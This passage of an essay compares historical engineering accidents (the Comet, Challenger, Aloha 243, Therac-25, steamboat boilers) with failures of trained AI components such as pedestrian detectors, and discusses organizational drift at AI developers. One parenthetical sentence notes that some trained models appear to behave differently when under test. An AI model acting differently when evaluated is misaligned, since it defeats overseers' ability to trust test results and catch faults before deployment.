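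Chance also played a part. Cabins built to the same drawings differ slightly in metal thickness and rivet fit, so they fail after different numbers of flights. Engineers call this variation scatter. At high stress, they expected the longest-lived specimen to last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, but the lives of the three complete aircraft differed by a factor of only 3.4.

Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, still had doubts. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical life was about 3,000. But he couldn't name a cause that the laboratory had missed, and he agreed that fatigue would be the most probable cause if investigators had eliminated all the others. Cohen accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba on that reasoning. He said only that the same cause was possible at Naples, where the wreckage lay too deep to recover.

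A later test shows how much such results vary. Atkinson and his colleagues put another Comet in a tank and saw the first crack after 5,248 cycles. They applied pressure without bending the wings, so the gentler loading may explain part of the difference from the first tank test.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, after earlier tests up to 2P | about 16,000 | Fatigue crack at a window corner |
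| Complete aircraft in the Farnborough tank | about 3,060 | Burst at an escape hatch |
| Aircraft tested by Atkinson and colleagues with pressure alone | 5,248 | First visible crack, at a cabin window |
| Aircraft lost off Elba | 1,290 | Broke up in flight from fatigue |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 | Lost in flight, cause never proved |

### What people get wrong about the windows

Three popular claims about the Comet crashes are each wrong or at least misleading: that the aircraft had square windows, that a passenger's window gave way, and that round windows solved the problem.

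The Comet's windows were rounded rectangles rather than squares. Atkinson and colleagues measured them at 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with a corner radius of 3 inches. The FAA calls them "squarish", which is fair if the word isn't taken to imply sharp corners.

No passenger window is known to have caused a crash. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, points out that the Elba aircraft failed at one of two small roof windows that covered radio aerials. The aircraft in the tank failed at an escape hatch, and nobody knows where the Naples aircraft failed. But the passenger windows were weak too. In the later tank test, cracks appeared at nine windows and two escape hatches, but not at the aerial windows.

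The cracks in that test began at rivet holes near the corners, where the stress was perhaps half the stress at the edge of the opening. Atkinson and colleagues thought that a rivet hole might triple the local stress, from 20,000 pounds per square inch in the surrounding skin to about 60,000 beside the hole, close to the strength of the alloy.

Rounder windows were therefore only part of the remedy. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, but when engineers tested it, its fatigue cracks also started at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*. De Havilland planned to use thicker metal and strengthen the openings, which would lower the stress in the whole area. A professor of metallurgy told the inquiry that lowering the stress mattered more than finding the exact spot where a crack had begun, because a badly drilled hole does little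 harm if the general stress is low.

### The verdict and the new rule

Cohen found that nobody had been negligent. De Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice, and the Board had shared its mistaken belief. He also excused the decision to resume flights. Only one Comet had been lost without explanation at that point, and no country routinely grounded a whole type of aircraft after one unexplained accident.

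Some of the evidence fits this verdict poorly. De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, had known that earlier loading might lengthen a specimen's life, but he thought 16,000 cycles left enough margin, and Cohen considered that reasonable at the time. Cohen also wrote that better methods of calculating cabin stress existed and that designers could usefully employ them more widely.

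The government accepted all his recommendations. The minister told the British parliament that the Comet 1 could not return to airline use without extensive and costly changes (Hansard, 1955). When an MP asked whether airliners with pressurised cabins would now need a tank test like the one at Farnborough to be certified, the minister said that, generally speaking, they would.

The rule that followed in July 1956, as the FAA quotes it, required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". This addressed both faults in de Havilland's specimen, which was incomplete and had already been used for strength tests.

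### Where the comparison holds

De Havilland tested something that differed from what it sold. A company that tests its pedestrian detector on its own pictures does much the same, because they come from places, seasons and cameras its staff happened to choose.

The reuse of the test section has an even closer match. Suppose the company sets aside 10,000 pictures for testing. Its engineers try forty versions of the detector on them and keep the one with the best score. That score is now too flattering, because they chose the version partly for its luck on those particular pictures. Nobody has cheated, and choosing the best version is sensible, just as testing a cabin to 2P was sensible. But the first use of the pictures has spoiled them for the second, and the result still looks like good news. The remedy is the same as in the 1956 rule, a final test on material that nobody has used before.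 (Some trained models also appear to behave differently when they are under test, a problem that no fuselage has.)

De Havilland's engineers also took the cabin's survival at 2P, which showed that it was strong, as evidence that it would last a long time. A detector's average score can mislead people in the same way. If only 1% of the pictures show people in dark clothes at night, the detector could miss every one of those people and still score 99%.

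The Comet's designers also went beyond previous experience, as a car company does when it sends its detector to a new city. De Havilland was in a better position because its engineers knew that they had doubled the cruising height and raised the pressure by half, so they gave the cabin special attention. The car company can list some of the ways the new city differs, such as more snow or different road signs, but it can't measure how far a given street lies outside its collection of pictures as dependably as a gauge measures pressure.

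### Where the comparison weakens

The Comet's cabin had a specification, and this is the difference from machine learning that matters most to whether AI is in the technical age. The cabin had to hold a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch for 10,000 flights. British rules since 1948 had also required the probability of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote", and the FAA suggests that the crashes could be blamed on a failure to meet that rule. The specification was sound, but verification failed because people were wrong about how to check the cabin against it. The Comet is a standard example of a technical-age accident, and no specification was missing, so it can't support the premise that missing specifications cause such accidents.

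The Comet case lends some support to a different argument. If good engineers could misjudge a component that had a clear specification, people working without one may well do worse. But this argument from analogy needs evidence about trained components.

Fatigue was also an old and well-studied problem. The first article on it dates from 1837, according to Aerossurance, and Cohen's assessors described the principles of designing against it as simple and widely known. Over a limited range, engineers can approximate the number of cycles *N* that a part survives as *C*/*S*^*m*, where *S* is the stress and *C* and *m* are constants they find by testing the material. If *m* is 5, for example, halving the stress makes the part last 32 times as long. Once the cabin had burst in the tank, the investigators could measure *S*, compare it with what they knew about the alloy and see why the cabin had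 failed so early. They could also see that the solution was to reduce *S*.

A detector's engineers have no equivalent of *S*. They can count how often the detector misses people in dark coats, and they may find that darkness and distance make misses more likely. But they have no quantity that they can measure in a picture of a new street to predict a miss with anything like the same confidence, or that they can reduce by changing the design, as thickening a part reduces *S*.

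The tank test was also unusually good evidence because every flight puts almost the same load on a cabin, so a few weeks of pumping could simulate years of service. Software is easier to test than metal in one way, because its mistakes can be repeated exactly. After a crash, engineers can show the detector the same picture a million times and get the same mistake every time. But they can't learn from those repetitions how the detector will perform on the next street, and no single street represents all the others.

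The tank test left out engine vibration and the jolts of take-off and landing, all of which add to fatigue, so the investigators knew that a real aircraft would fail sooner than the one in the tank. They guessed that 3,060 cycles in the tank were equivalent to about 2,500 flights. The makers of a detector may also suspect that it will do worse on the road than in their tests, but they have much less information for estimating how much worse.

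Finally, the remedy lasted. De Havilland's redesigned Comet 4 entered airline service in 1958. Boeing and other manufacturers adopted fail-safe design, in which other parts of the structure take over the load when one part cracks, and the structure stops cracks from spreading. Engineers kept the method and extended it, though the FAA lists later accidents that involved fatigue, including one in 1988 in which a Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its upper fuselage.

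Fail-safe design may be the lesson from the Comet that AI companies can use most directly, because it works without anyone predicting where a crack will start. A radar that stops the car for any solid object works on the same principle. Modern aircraft rules also rely on inspectors to find damage before it becomes dangerous. That was hard on the Comet, where Atkinson and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the time to failure had passed by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long. With a detector, there may be nothing for inspectors to find, because a blind spot is there from the start and doesn't grow between inspections.

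### What one case can show

The loss of a Comet off Elba shows that careful organizations do not always prevent accidents. A competent company can exceed every requirement, share its assumptions with its regulator and still sell a machine that kills people for a reason neither of them suspected.

One case is not enough to estimate how common such accidents are, and the Comet is famous partly because investigators solved it. They could solve it because the Elba aircraft lay in water shallow enough for salvage. If both aircraft had crashed where the second one did, the evidence for fatigue would have been much weaker.

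The Comet's other accidents also fit the technical age less well. Two Comets had already crashed while trying to take off, at Rome in 1952 and at Karachi in 1953. People first blamed the pilots for raising the nose too far, and it became clear only later that the wing lost lift too easily in that position. A third broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and an Indian court attributed the breakup to gusts or to the pilot's handling of the controls. An author could have used one of these accidents as an example of the human-factors age. A single type of aircraft also cannot show whether technologies pass through the ages in order.

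The two Mediterranean crashes differ from each other. Elba comes close to Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, since the belief about 2P was reasonable, widely shared and false. Before the Naples flight, people decided to carry passengers again even though everyone involved knew that something had destroyed a Comet and that they had not found out what. They had good reasons for thinking they had dealt with every likely cause, but because they knowingly went ahead without finding the actual one, Naples is easier than Elba to explain by how organizations behave.

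## The reply that technical accidents were organizational decisions

Every technical accident involves a decision to use the technology. De Havilland's engineers misunderstood metal fatigue, but managers decided to put passengers on the Comet. Similarly, someone has to decide to install a boiler in a mill, and a pedestrian detector reaches the road only after a company releases it. If the company couldn't tell how the detector would behave, it chose to release it anyway. Critics of the technical-age argument can therefore accept that nobody can specify a trained component but draw the opposite conclusion, that who decides where to use a component matters more when less is known about it.

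In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1994) gave this view some support before trained components were common. Computers had caused few serious accidents by then, which she attributed to engineers' restraint in letting them control dangerous equipment. Such restraint works even if nobody understands why programs fail. She thought this restraint was weakening as the economic benefits of computers became clear. *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*, a blog post about the article, quotes her hope that engineers could use the history of steam to "learn from the past before we repeat the same mistakes".

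### Warnings before disasters

Until the late 1970s, explaining technological disasters was almost entirely a job for engineers. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) credits the British sociologist Barry Turner with changing this. Turner studied a series of disasters for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and found that each had followed warnings that nobody heeded. He called the disasters failures of foresight. This raised the question of why competent people had missed the warnings, which sociologists could study as well as engineers could. Turner accepted that acting on such warnings is often very hard in practice.

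Examples are still easy to find. The New Atlantis's *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen," why didn't anyone stop it?* describes well-placed observers who know almost at once what caused an air disaster, and who in some cases had predicted it. But anyone who looks backwards from a disaster will find warnings that came true. A large organization may receive hundreds of warnings a year that are not followed by a disaster. It is hard to say how much weight the correct warning deserved without knowing how many others there were.

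The sociologist Diane Vaughan looked much more closely at a single case, the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings could fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

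In 1996, Vaughan published her explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the O-rings on earlier flights and had openly recorded it. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable, until a condition that had once broken the rules became normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) stresses that her account has no villains. The managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and did not knowingly trade lives for a schedule. The schedule still mattered because it had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop one had to prove it was unsafe.

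A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each flight has a probability *p* of disaster, the probability of *n* safe flights is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if one flight in 25 were fatal on average, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 38% of the time.

### The same argument about AI developers

Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs apply this history to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger were not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards beforehand and social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. The paper groups these failures into six "unlearned lessons", including permanent rush and hostility to bad news. For example, when a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that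 the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, the department changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it.

Kroll and colleagues also answer the argument from missing specifications. They say that developers came to see machine learning as a wholly new kind of software and so widely abandoned the ordinary practice of writing requirements. On this view, the developers are partly to blame for the missing specification. That is fair for requirements a developer could have written down, such as the speeds at which a car may rely on its detector, but not for the missing rule about which images contain a pedestrian. The paper leaves open whether Leveson's method needs changes for AI systems, which developers often specify "inductively rather than procedurally"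 (by giving examples).

One of its AI cases also fits poorly with the claim about known hazards. A healthcare program in the United States selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a measure of illness. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how much care they needed. Its developers had worried about bias but had not realized that using costs to measure illness would produce it.

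Barkett and colleagues make a more systematic comparison. They take four mechanisms from the literature on organizations and look for them at the companies that build the most advanced AI models:

- Production pressure: companies compete to release first, so whoever argues for caution has to win the argument.
- False assurance from prior success: a model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve.
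- Structural secrecy: safety researchers' findings may never reach the people who decide on releases.
- Erosion of independent oversight: the companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American regulator.

They think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA was. NASA drifted away from mature procedures, while the AI companies are mostly little more than a decade old and have few procedures to drift from.

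### How the two papers chose their cases

Both papers use disasters that were already well suited to an organizational explanation. Kroll and colleagues draw on what they call "several salient examples" and match each lesson with disasters in which earlier research had found it at work. Chernobyl appears under three of the six lessons. Barkett and colleagues use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, which they "selected for their records". They acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure.

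Both papers lack a comparison group, such as organizations that worked under the same pressures without a disaster, or disasters like the one off Elba, where a court looked for negligence and found none. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in all five industries it covered, from oil to healthcare, which makes it plausible that AI companies have the problem too. But if nearly every organization under pressure drifts, drift alone can't explain why only some have disasters.

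Interpretations of the Three Mile Island accident differ. Barkett and colleagues argue that the operators had spent years handling small faults with informal workarounds, which became standard practice and left them unprepared for a serious fault. Perrow saw the accident as a coincidence of trivial failures. In Downer's summary of Perrow's account, moisture from a blocked filter tripped some valves, and the backup valves were closed. A tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were closed, and a relief valve failed while its indicator gave the wrong reading. Barkett and colleagues call their explanation complementary to Perrow's. Yet theirs implies that better reporting could have prevented the accident, while Perrow's implies that nobody could have picked out these faults from countless similar ones.

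The claim that people knew the hazards is also in tension with Vaughan's research, on which both papers rely. People at NASA knew about the damage to the O-rings but, in her account, did not recognise it as a fatal danger, which is why they could launch in good conscience.

The evidence about AI companies is indirect as well. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and to companies that revised their safety policies, then concede that "consistency is not proof", because companies learning from experience might look the same as companies that are drifting. They suggest checking whether policies change after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or loosen after competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. They leave that work to future researchers.

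### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, have organizational causes, but he objects to the assumption that all of them do, apart from the chance combinations that Perrow described. If a part breaks, sociologists usually infer that somebody tested it badly or ignored a warning. Downer thinks a part can break even when everyone did their job well.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 on a short flight between Hawaiian islands had climbed to 24,000 feet when an 18-foot stretch of its upper fuselage tore away. The pilots landed the aircraft with passengers in the front rows strapped into their seats in the open air. One flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

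Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Its engineers divided the skin into panels 10 inches square, with a tear strap along each edge to turn a crack aside. A rupture was supposed to make one panel flap open and let the air out gently. They also allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches, across two panels, because they thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade. They tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as planned. To check for fatigue, they pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they expected in an aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

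Boeing had tested a new, dry, properly glued fuselage, so the test did not reproduce what happened to this aircraft, which had flown in sea air since 1969. In some early 737s, the glue between overlapping sheets of skin had not bonded properly. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which strained the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow to 40 inches between two inspections. On this aircraft, the cracks lay in a row and joined almost at once into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not stop.

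A fully realistic test would have needed hundreds or thousands of aircraft and several decades. Any shorter test depends on a theory about which conditions matter, so an error in the theory can carry over into the test. Downer therefore counts Aloha 243 as an epistemic accident. On this view, the engineers were not negligent, because their belief about cracks was reasonable given the available evidence.

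Aloha 243 was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense either. One large part failed from a single familiar cause, fatigue, rather than from a combination of small faults. Downer also expects normal and epistemic accidents to have different consequences. The coincidence at Three Mile Island would probably never happen again, and engineers learned little about valves from it. But other 737s of the same age and design as Aloha's would have torn open sooner or later, and the investigation changed how engineers thought about cracks. He expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative technologies, where engineers have less experience to correct their theories. By contrast, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the panel blowout on a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon to a simple, preventable error.

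Aloha is a less clear example than Downer needs. He reports that the industry had long known about imperfections in early 737 fuselages that led to cracking. American investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, which he mentions only in a footnote, along with the airline's protest that it had followed the rules. He says his case doesn't depend on Aloha, because if some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best knowledge is uncertain, then epistemic accidents must exist. This is a good argument that they exist, but it can't show that they are common, in AI or elsewhere.

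### False beliefs and learned rules

The idea also applies to people who build trained components. They assume that their training pictures resemble the places where customers will use the system, that the labels are right, and that a good score on new pictures means the system has learned what they intended. In 2016 researchers trained a program to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It largely learned to tell unsmiling people from smiling ones, because the criminals' photographs came from the police and the others were ordinary pictures of people smiling.

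Here the false assumption, that criminals don't smile, was partly in the learned rule itself, and nobody had written it down. Boeing's engineers could write down their belief about cracks, and a colleague could have challenged it. In a careful organization, a second person checks important judgements, but that person has little to check if nobody knows what the rule is.

AI also differs from the Aloha case in a way that supports the organizational side. Boeing's engineers thought they understood how cracks grew. The makers of a pedestrian detector know that they can't say exactly what it has learned, and they expect it to miss some people. If they release it anyway and it misses a man in a dark coat, they can hardly claim that a well-founded belief proved false. So many surprising AI accidents may not be epistemic in Downer's strict sense, even though nobody could have predicted them in detail.

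### A counterfactual test

Resolving the dispute requires a way to tell which accidents management could have prevented. One option is to ask which decision, based on what was known at the time, would have prevented the accident, and what the organization would have had to give up to make it. The decision has to be more specific than "be more careful", and somebody must have had a reason to make it before the accident.

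The loss from stopping a launch at a warning sign has to be counted for every launch that looked the same beforehand. Suppose a warning sign comes before *n* launches, stopping a launch means a loss of *c*, and a disaster means a loss of *L*. If a fraction *p* of those launches would end in disaster, always stopping loses *nc* and saves *npL*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. In hindsight *p* looks like 1, because people remember only the launch that failed.

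On 8 September 1803 the boiler of a high-pressure engine blew up at Greenwich. *why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who calls it "the usual tale". The boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. A decision to keep a trained person at the engine would have prevented the explosion and cost very little. High-pressure steam was new and poorly understood in 1803, but the knowledge needed to prevent this explosion already existed, since somebody had trained the boy.

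American steamboats are a harder case. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, the economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain why most of their boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept up steam during a stop to save time, but the engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen knew that explosions were linked to low water, but not why. Some thought water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Others thought adding water to an overheated boiler would make it burst, a belief that could have deterred an engineer from refilling it. In experiments between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved both theories.

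People could make the right decision without the right theory of why boilers exploded. A bill that failed in Congress in 1832 would have banned crews from building up steam at a stop without an adequate supply of water. This precaution delayed the boat at every landing, and only a tiny fraction of landings ended in an explosion, so *c* was small but *p* was very small too. In the years before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that worked while the boat stood still, so crews could take the precaution without delaying it.

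Langlois and colleagues found that explosions per million person-miles fell from about 0.08 in 1825 to less than 0.006 in 1851, before the first federal law that had much effect. They credit many small technical improvements, and suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules. They also think concentrated ownership may have helped, because an owner with a larger share of a boat had more reason to train and supervise the crew. This history partly supports both sides, but it counts against the view that management could achieve little until the science was ready.

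NASA could have waited for warmer weather to launch Challenger. Engineers who knew the boosters had recommended this the evening before, and could give a specific reason. Waiting would have meant another delay in a schedule that had already slipped several times. Even if a delay was a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew, postponing was worthwhile once the risk of disaster exceeded one in a thousand.

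Downer objects to explanations of this kind in general, because engineers always have unresolved doubts about complex machines, and anyone who waited for all of them to go away would never fly. He is right that a doubt later proved correct may have looked like many others at the time. But a rule against launching in freezing weather would still have let the shuttle fly for most of the year. Stopping all flights when engineers first found damaged O-rings would have been much more disruptive, and it is less clear that managers were wrong to reject that option given what they knew then. Challenger was therefore an organizational accident more because of the decision made the evening before launch than because of the years of drift that Vaughan made famous.

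**The Comet.** A fatigue test on a complete, unused cabin would probably have revealed the weakness before the crash off Elba, and de Havilland could have afforded one. But its engineers believed they had already answered the question of fatigue, so they had little reason to choose this test over the many others possible. The Elba crash therefore counts as mainly technical, despite what the chief structural engineer knew about earlier loading. The Naples crash counts as organizational because there was a clear reason to make one specific decision, which was to keep the aircraft grounded until someone found the cause, even though that would have been expensive.

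### When the reply fits every accident

The test distinguishes Greenwich from Elba, but the statement that someone decided to use the technology does not. That statement is true of both, and of any accident with any machine, because a machine can hurt people only if someone uses it. If the only decision that would have prevented an accident was never to use the technology, the reply does not explain why that accident happened. The decision to use it may still be a good reason to make the company pay the victims, who had no part in that decision.

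Downer's argument can become just as empty, because all engineering knowledge is incomplete and after any accident somebody can find a belief that turned out to be false. The labourer at Greenwich presumably believed he could stop the engine safely, but nobody would blame that explosion on the limits of human knowledge.

Whether the pedestrian detector's failure was organizational depends on details that an investigator could find out. Suppose it missed the man in the dark coat because the company had few pictures taken at night, and its engineers had said so. The company could have taken a specific step at moderate cost, either collecting more night pictures or restricting the system to daylight, so the accident was organizational. The healthcare program is similar, since its developers could probably have compared its scores with how ill the patients were. Now suppose the company had tens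 of thousands of pictures of people in dark clothes at night, the detector did well on all of them, and it missed this man because of an odd reflection on a wet road that nobody had thought to photograph. In that case, the company would have had no clear reason to choose any particular extra test.

Even without foreseeing the reflection, the company could have lowered the car's speed in the dark or added a radar. Its engineers knew the detector would miss someone, so they had a reason to consider both. How far management could have prevented the accident depends mainly on what these precautions would have cost and whether anyone would still have bought the car.

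## How safety engineering took in conventional software

When companies began to use software to control dangerous machines, safety engineers could not measure it by their usual methods, and they have a similar problem with trained models. Engineers now accept software in airliners, power stations and car brakes, and how they came to do so is the closest precedent for accepting a trained model such as a pedestrian detector.

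### Why software did not fit

Safety engineers were used to parts that wear out. They could run a thousand valves for a thousand hours, count the broken ones and calculate a failure rate. If a valve fails to close once in a thousand attempts, two valves in series should both fail about once in a million attempts, provided they fail independently. Engineers combine such numbers in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and branches down to the failures that could cause it.

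Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are present from the first day. Every fault is a design mistake that all copies share, so running a second copy doesn't protect against it.

Programs still appear to fail at random, because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and only some of them trigger a fault. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering one and the program receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). But engineers can't look up *p* in a table of past failures, as they would for a valve, because each program is a new design.

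### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. For shallow tumours it used a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-rays, absorbing most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main hazard was the strong beam reaching a patient without the target or filter in the way.

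An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which a single programmer had developed over several years, partly from code for older machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the company's safety analysis of March 1983. The analysts treated the computer as hardware that might break and excluded programming errors from the fault tree, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, with no justification.

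Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program was setting magnets during that time, and a coding fault made it stop checking for edits after the first part of that task. As a result, one routine moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam at X-ray strength.

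The machine stopped and displayed a dose that looked far too low, with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed and the beam fired again. Her patient should have received 180 rads. The estimate from later simulations was 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months later. In April the same thing happened to another of her patients, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, which appeared only when they typed quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him about the typing speed.

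The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault. During setup, a routine added one to a counter on every pass, and the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed a button just as the counter returned to zero, and the patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

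AECL's managers had meanwhile ignored several warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company's engineers could not reproduce the problem, but they suspected a faulty switch, modified it and claimed this made the machine safer by at least "five orders of magnitude". A consultant for the clinic recommended an independent check on the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one, but AECL did not install it. When the hospital in Yakima reported an earlier suspected overdose, AECL replied that its machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

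The Therac-20 had the same fault that killed the patients in Tyler. A physicist in Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited entries on the screen. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time.

The Tyler deaths look organizational under the test from the previous section. AECL could have kept a protection it already knew how to build, and the Hamilton overdose had given it a reason to reconsider. The independent turntable check would probably have prevented the last overdose in Yakima too. The case for calling the first overdose organizational is weaker, because the company had no reported injury to act on. Preventing these overdoses didn't require a better theory of software, because an interlock works whatever the program does.

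### Different programs with the same mistakes

Copies of one program fail together, but programs written separately might not. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails independently with probability *p*, at least two fail together with a probability of about 3*p*². For *p* = 1/1,000, that is three in a million. Airbus used a pair of separately written programs to control the A310's wing slats and flaps.

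Knight and Leveson published a test of this idea in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in the specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

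Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to fewer than 130 cases in which two or more failed at once. There were 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification did not cause either mistake. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

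They added that one small program may not represent all software, and that several versions may still be better than one. But even a small overlap in failures removes much of the benefit. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and a tenth of those failures affect all three, those shared failures alone occur more than 30 times as often as the formula predicts. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models make code so cheap to produce. Programs from one language model seem less likely to fail independently than programs from 27 students.

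### A billion hours

When lives depend on a system, engineers have traditionally asked for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion over one to ten hours of operation. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, one copy of a program would run for about 114,000 years on average before its first failure. Testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, because a program failing at exactly that rate would have a chance of *e*⁻³, or about 5%, of running that long without failing.

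Testing several copies at once shortens the wait, but Butler and Finelli thought such systems were too expensive to test more than about ten. Ten copies that run for a year without failing add up to 87,600 hours, which by the same calculation supports a claim of about one failure in 29,000 hours, far short of one in a billion. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

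Some researchers hoped to predict a program's reliability from how its failure rate fell during debugging. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, with the program processing ten inputs a second. Waiting for the 23rd fault to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

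Programs that rarely act are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try ten inputs a second, they could reach the same standard in about 16 months. They would also need to know the right answer to every test, and working that out can take longer than running the test. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a company that merely follows a standard may miss such chances to reduce risk.

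### What the standards settled on

Engineers could not measure most critical programs to the level they wanted, so they turned to evidence about how people had built them. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine learning, distinguishes evidence of safe behaviour in the field from evidence of a responsible engineering process. The main software standards rely heavily on evidence about the process. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, ISO 26262 adapts it for cars, and DO-178C covers aircraft software.

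The process starts from hazards because earlier projects had gone wrong mostly in their requirements rather than their code. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual in having coding errors at all. Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 from errors engineers found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could endanger a spacecraft came mostly from mistaken or missing requirements and from misunderstandings of how the software had to work with the rest of the system.

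Engineers often draw the process as a V. They work down the left side from the hazard to the code, then up the right side, testing each level. Suppose AECL had developed the Therac-25 this way.

| Level | What engineers write on the way down | How they check it on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The strong beam reaches a patient without the target and filter in its path | Hospital staff and safety engineers judge whether the finished machine protects patients in real use |
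| System requirement | The strong beam shall stay off unless a sensor confirms that the target and filter are in place | Testers leave the turntable in the wrong position, put a dose meter in the patient's place and try to fire |
| Software requirement | Before each pulse, the program shall block the beam unless its strength and the turntable's position both match the chosen treatment | Testers run the routines together and change the treatment while the magnets are still moving |
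| Code | A short routine compares the three values | Testers try every combination of values, and every counter at its largest value |

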